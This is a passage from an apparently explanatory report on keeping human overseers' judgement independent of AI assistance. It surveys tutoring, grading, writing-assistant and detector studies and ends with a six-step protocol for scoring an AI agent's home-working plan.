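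An AI can also give hints instead of the answer. In a separate experiment with 315 people, Kumar and colleagues had an AI tutor ask questions and give hints on mathematics problems. The people it tutored then solved similar problems alone and got about 59% right, compared with 42% for a control group. When two simulated classmates who made deliberate mistakes joined the tutor, participants got 65% right, though this was not significantly better than the tutor alone. The control group received no feedback and no group received full solutions, so the experiment can't show that hints are better than answers.

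*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) did compare guidance with answers, on creative tasks. Neither improved people's later unaided performance, and those given guidance tended to do worse than those given answers (*p* = 0.064). The researchers suggest that the guidance gave people too much to take in. Hints may suit problems with a known method better than open-ended ones, but these two experiments differ in too many ways to establish that.

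Dietz proposes that overseers decide what a good answer must contain and that the AI only check which answers contain it. An expert reads several AI answers to a question, highlights important passages and writes notes, such as "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity" for a question about avocado farming. The AI turns each note into a standard question, which the expert can edit and then classes as essential, desirable or something to avoid. The AI then looks for matches in every answer and shows the quotes it found, so the expert can see whether the criterion is too broad or too narrow before adopting it.

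Under this arrangement the AI never proposes a verdict for the expert to approve, and anyone who disagrees with a score can trace it to a particular criterion. But Dietz describes a prototype and reports no experiment with users. The experts also begin by reading AI answers, so they might never think of a point that all the answers omit. Dietz recommends hiding the systems' names and shuffling the answers, which would reduce favouritism but wouldn't help experts notice missing points. It would help if the experts wrote a few criteria before reading anything.

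### Two assistants instead of one

In Kumar and colleagues' writing experiment, a third group worked with both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, each with its own role. For argumentative essays, one model raised counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence. For creative essays, one focused on imagination and voice and the other on structure.

| | No AI | One general assistant | Two specialised assistants |
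|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between writers' ideas | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.737 |
| Gain in essay quality over no AI (scale of 1 to 5) | – | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Writers with two assistants produced ideas roughly as varied as those of people working alone. But the direct comparison between one assistant and two was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.065), so the second assistant's benefit is uncertain. The assistants differed in role as well as number between the groups, so one assistant told to play both roles might have done as well.

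More people in the group with two assistants felt overwhelmed or confused. One said that suggestions popping up from each in turn made them "less sure about my direction".

The experiment measured how much writers differed from one another, which is different from how independently each writer thought. Writers could find two assistants that agree harder to resist than one, even though models often share errors. Researchers could test this with the procedure in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), in which people record a prediction and their confidence, read advice from one or more AIs, and then decide again.

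### Showing writers what they have borrowed

Welzel and Vincent built an editor in which writers paste in any AI text they have consulted. As they write, bars at the side show how similar their draft is to the AI text. Four university students tried the editor while thinking aloud. One saw a bar jump after pasting in AI text and found this helpful. Another tried to make the bars go "lower, like down, down". A third decided from the bars that they "could rely more" on the AI.

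With four participants and no comparison group, the study can't show that the display changes how people write. The display may also encourage paraphrasing, which is the easiest way to lower the bars but leaves the AI's idea in place. The writer might later remember that idea as their own, as in Zindulka and colleagues' experiment.

An organisation could instead audit finished verdicts with a detector of AI-generated ideas, such as IdeaLens. It flagged 68% of the stories people wrote from AI outlines, and its threshold allows about 1% false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 verdicts took their ideas from an AI, a detector with those rates would flag 68 of them, miss 32 and wrongly flag 9 of the other 900. If the overseers who wrote those 900 had asked an AI to write up their own notes, the false-alarm rate might be nearer 6.8%, which was IdeaLens's rate on AI prose from strict human outlines. That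 would mean about 61 false alarms, almost half of all flags. Nobody has measured these rates on overseers' verdicts, so a flag might justify asking for someone's notes but not accusing them of anything.

### A protocol for one written verdict

Suppose an AI agent has written a home-working plan for a firm. An overseer has to score the plan out of ten and write a page explaining the score, and can consult a second AI system from another developer.

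| Step | In this case | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write criteria before opening the plan | It must provide for training new staff and must not claim savings without a source | Reasoning, partly from Dietz's untested proposal |
| 2. Read the plan, then record a score, confidence and reasons before using AI | 4 out of 10, fairly confident, because trainees have nobody to learn from | Experiments show more arguments of one's own, given enough time, but not resistance to later advice |
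| 3. Ask the second AI for evidence and objections, but no score, and don't show it the first verdict | It finds a pilot in which trainees came in two days a week | Experiments give limited support to evidence without a verdict; Everett and colleagues' later analysis supports withholding the first verdict |
| 4. Record a final score and explain any change | 5, because the firm could copy the pilot's arrangement | Reasoning |
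| 5. Write the page unaided, ask an AI to list language errors, and correct them by hand | The overseer fixes two typos but refuses to change "may" to "will" | Reasoning, based on experiments showing that AI rewriting changes texts |
| 6. Send the manager both scores, with a score from the second AI that the overseer has not seen | The AI's score is 8, so the manager reviews the case | Experiments support separate verdicts for average accuracy, but not for catching the AI's errors |

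The third step has limited support from Jain and colleagues, whose raters did better with evidence alone until they had gained practice. The sixth step differs from what Berger and colleagues tested. In their arrangement, a second unaided person settled disagreements and often sided with the AI when it was wrong. Here the manager has the overseer's written reasons, which might reduce that problem, though no experiment shows this.

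The overseer never sees the AI's score, so that score can't narrow the gap between 5 and 8 that leads the manager to review the case.

The main drawback of the full protocol is the time it takes. In Zhi and colleagues' trial, people who had only 10 minutes and got the chatbot late wrote the worst essays. An organisation with too many cases would probably do better to apply the protocol to a random sample than to rush it on every case. The sample should include some plans with known faults, which overseers judge without AI help. Their scores on those plans would show whether their unaided judgement was still accurate or had drifted towards the AI's, as people's first answers did in Glickman and Sharot's experiments.
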